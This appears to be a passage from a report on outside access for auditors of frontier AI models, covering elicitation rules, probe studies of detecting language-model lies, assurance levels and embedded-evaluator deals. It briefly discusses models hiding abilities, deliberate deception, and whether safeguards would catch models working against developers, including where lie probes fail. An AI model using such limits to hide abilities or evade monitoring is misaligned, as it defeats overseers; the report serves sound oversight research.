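- **Measure 3.5** covers monitoring after release. It requires developers to give external evaluators the model version with the fewest safeguards, along with its reasoning.
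- **Appendix 3.2** covers elicitation itself. Charnock and colleagues read it as allowing developers to offer extras, such as a custom loss function, to reduce the risk that evaluators miss an ability or that a model hides one.
- **Appendix 3.3** requires tests of how well safeguards hold up against attack, which may call for fine-tuning.
- **Appendix 3.4** covers resources and contains the guideline of 20 business days.

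The Code also calls for adequate staff and computing budgets, but the 20 days is the only resource figure Charnock and colleagues quote. Evaluators would struggle to use the Code to insist on fine-tuning, since a developer could argue that AL1 is appropriate for its model.

A separate standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access whenever users can fine-tune the model. Under that rule, Google would have to provide this access for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but OpenAI would not have to for GPT-6 Astra. The rule is simple and fair to developers, but it does not account for theft, since someone with a stolen copy of Astra could train it in any way they wanted.

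### Can more data or computing replace access?

Goyal and colleagues measured how far auditors could make up for limited access with more data or computing. They trained a *probe*, a small neural network that takes in whatever an auditor can see of a model and estimates what the auditor wants to know. They varied three resources:

- **Access.** The probe saw only the model's output at first. They then added its probabilities or raw scores, and then its hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output.
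- **Data.** This was the number of queries or transcripts.
- **Compute.** This was the number of parameters in the probe, not the amount of computing used to run the audited model.

They trained probes on every combination of access and data, and drew lines connecting combinations that performed equally well. If a line connects much access and little data with little access and much data, an auditor can use more of one to make up for having less of the other.

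The first task was to estimate how much a model's average prediction differs between two groups of people, such as men and women applying for a loan. With f(x) for the model's prediction and A for the group, the gap is

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

The second task was to catch a developer who secretly returns the model's response to a different input, and the third was to detect lies by a language model. The measure for both tasks was AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen dishonest response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

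| Task and audited models | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group gap: 1,650 small classifiers | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with moderately large probes | Error fell by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Swapped responses: 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rose by about 0.19 in total, from 0.50 | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped |
| Lies: four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | The first hidden layer added 0.13, and each later one at most 0.01 | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | A 25-fold increase added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

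The group gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs hardly needs to look inside the model. In the second task, an auditor can't tell from a yes or no alone which input produced it, so no amount of data helped until the auditor could see more than the prediction.

The lie detection results show most clearly how far extra data can substitute for access to hidden layers. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, so 30 times as much data nearly made up for the missing layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they averaged 0.98. The effect of extra data also varied between models. For Mistral, it could fully replace the hidden layers, so a rule based on tests of one model might require too much or too little access to another.

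The high scores apply only to the kind of lie used in training, in which a system prompt told the model to deceive. With the most data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 on those lies to 0.67 on other kinds. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance when the model changed its normal answer under pressure. More access sometimes made the results worse, possibly because the probes had learned details specific to the original lies. The plotted trade-offs also use the best of 64 runs, chosen using the test data, so an auditor with one attempt would probably do worse.

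Goyal and colleagues never fine-tuned the models they audited. The highest level of access they tested let the probe read hidden layers, and they left access to weights for future work. Their results therefore can't show how much training access would help. Other evidence suggests that more data would be a poor substitute for training access, since extra test questions don't reduce elicitation error. Reading activations wasn't enough for the blue team in the auditing game either.

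A similar study of training access could use password-locked models. Researchers would vary the numbers of prompts and demonstrations and whether training was allowed, then measure how much of the hidden ability each combination recovered.

### How much confidence an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which classify audits by how much confidence they justify. It stresses that its cost estimates are very uncertain.

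| Level | Duration | Access to the model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Prompts to several versions, reasoning and raw token scores | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access and the ability to remove all safeguards | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Weights, training data and hardware checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

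At AAL-1, auditors can report that they found no evidence of a dangerous ability, but they may miss one that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal. The paper says higher assurance will probably require deeper access, such as fine-tuning. It recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026.

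The levels cover the whole company as well as the model, because a favourable result for one product can be misleading. The developer may also have internal research models and versions fine-tuned for particular customers. An audit of GPT-6 Astra, for example, wouldn't establish how GPT-6 Astra Law behaves.

Even an AAL-1 audit would cost at least four times as much as Epoch AI's FrontierMath grant, so few university groups could pay for one.

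### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised outsiders "employee-like access" too. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as a partner. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

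The right to publish was harder to agree on. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over the reports, according to Reuters' sources. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the agreement announced a week later. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo gives some of its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

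| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Offices, company hardware and internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with relevant training data and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
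| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question | OpenAI can redact confidential information, and Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions |

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is in the highest tier and gets more access than the others. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where it is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

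Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

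The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the access falls short. He quotes a further restriction that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, notes that METR's assessment will also be narrower than METR had proposed.

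It is unclear whether any of these evaluators are allowed to fine-tune a model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's description of what it may share, including model checkpoints, source code and training data, but does not mention permission to train. Apollo also gets tools and computing for independent tests, which might include some training.

The OpenAI assessments mainly concern whether models work against their developers and whether safeguards would catch them. A hospital won't learn from them how well Astra could read scans after training on the hospital's records.

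### What the law requires

No law yet appears to give outsiders a right to fine-tune a frontier model. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to specifying access for auditors. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines to give their auditors access to "all relevant data and premises". This duty does not apply to a company just because it develops AI, and the article contains nothing about training a model.

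New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that if an audit only compares a tool's average outputs between groups, a right to plenty of data would be more useful than a right to inspect the model. A law about dangerous capabilities would need different terms.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these so narrowly that the Hugging Face breach didn't qualify. In July 2026, members of the US Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create audit requirements for frontier developers.

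For now, American developers are mostly bound by their own promises. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document at the White House in September that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, so the companies can still choose their evaluators and decide what to show them.

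### A few insiders or many outsiders

An evaluator inside the company can find things that no outsider could, such as a problem with an unreleased model or a test that the developer ran but never published. But the developer decides who comes in, so evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. More than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter about this problem on 18 September. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports their minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings.

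Accenture may have trouble meeting the second condition because it earns money helping businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic also pays for its evaluation work directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* would require auditors at AAL-3 to get their funding from someone other than the company they audit.

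Outsiders who buy access like any other customer don't need the developer to choose them, and they try things a small team might not think of. The more groups there are, the more likely at least one will find a given flaw. But if the flaw appears only after fine-tuning, every group that can only prompt the model will miss it.

The discovery of emergent misalignment is the best argument for giving many outsiders moderate access. Betley and colleagues found it without working on site at OpenAI or having access to its source code. A team of six working inside a company for four months on a list of agreed questions might never have thought to look for it.

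Embedded evaluators are still better for checking a developer's conduct or its unreleased models. But a few hundred vetted groups with access to a fine-tuning interface would probably learn more about what training does to a released model. The developer would also need to supervise each group less, and would not have to show them its source code or research plans. The main risk is that a group leaks or misuses a version of the model that lacks safeguards. The developer could reduce that risk by giving new groups filtered training first and reserving unfiltered training for groups with a good record and secure facilities.
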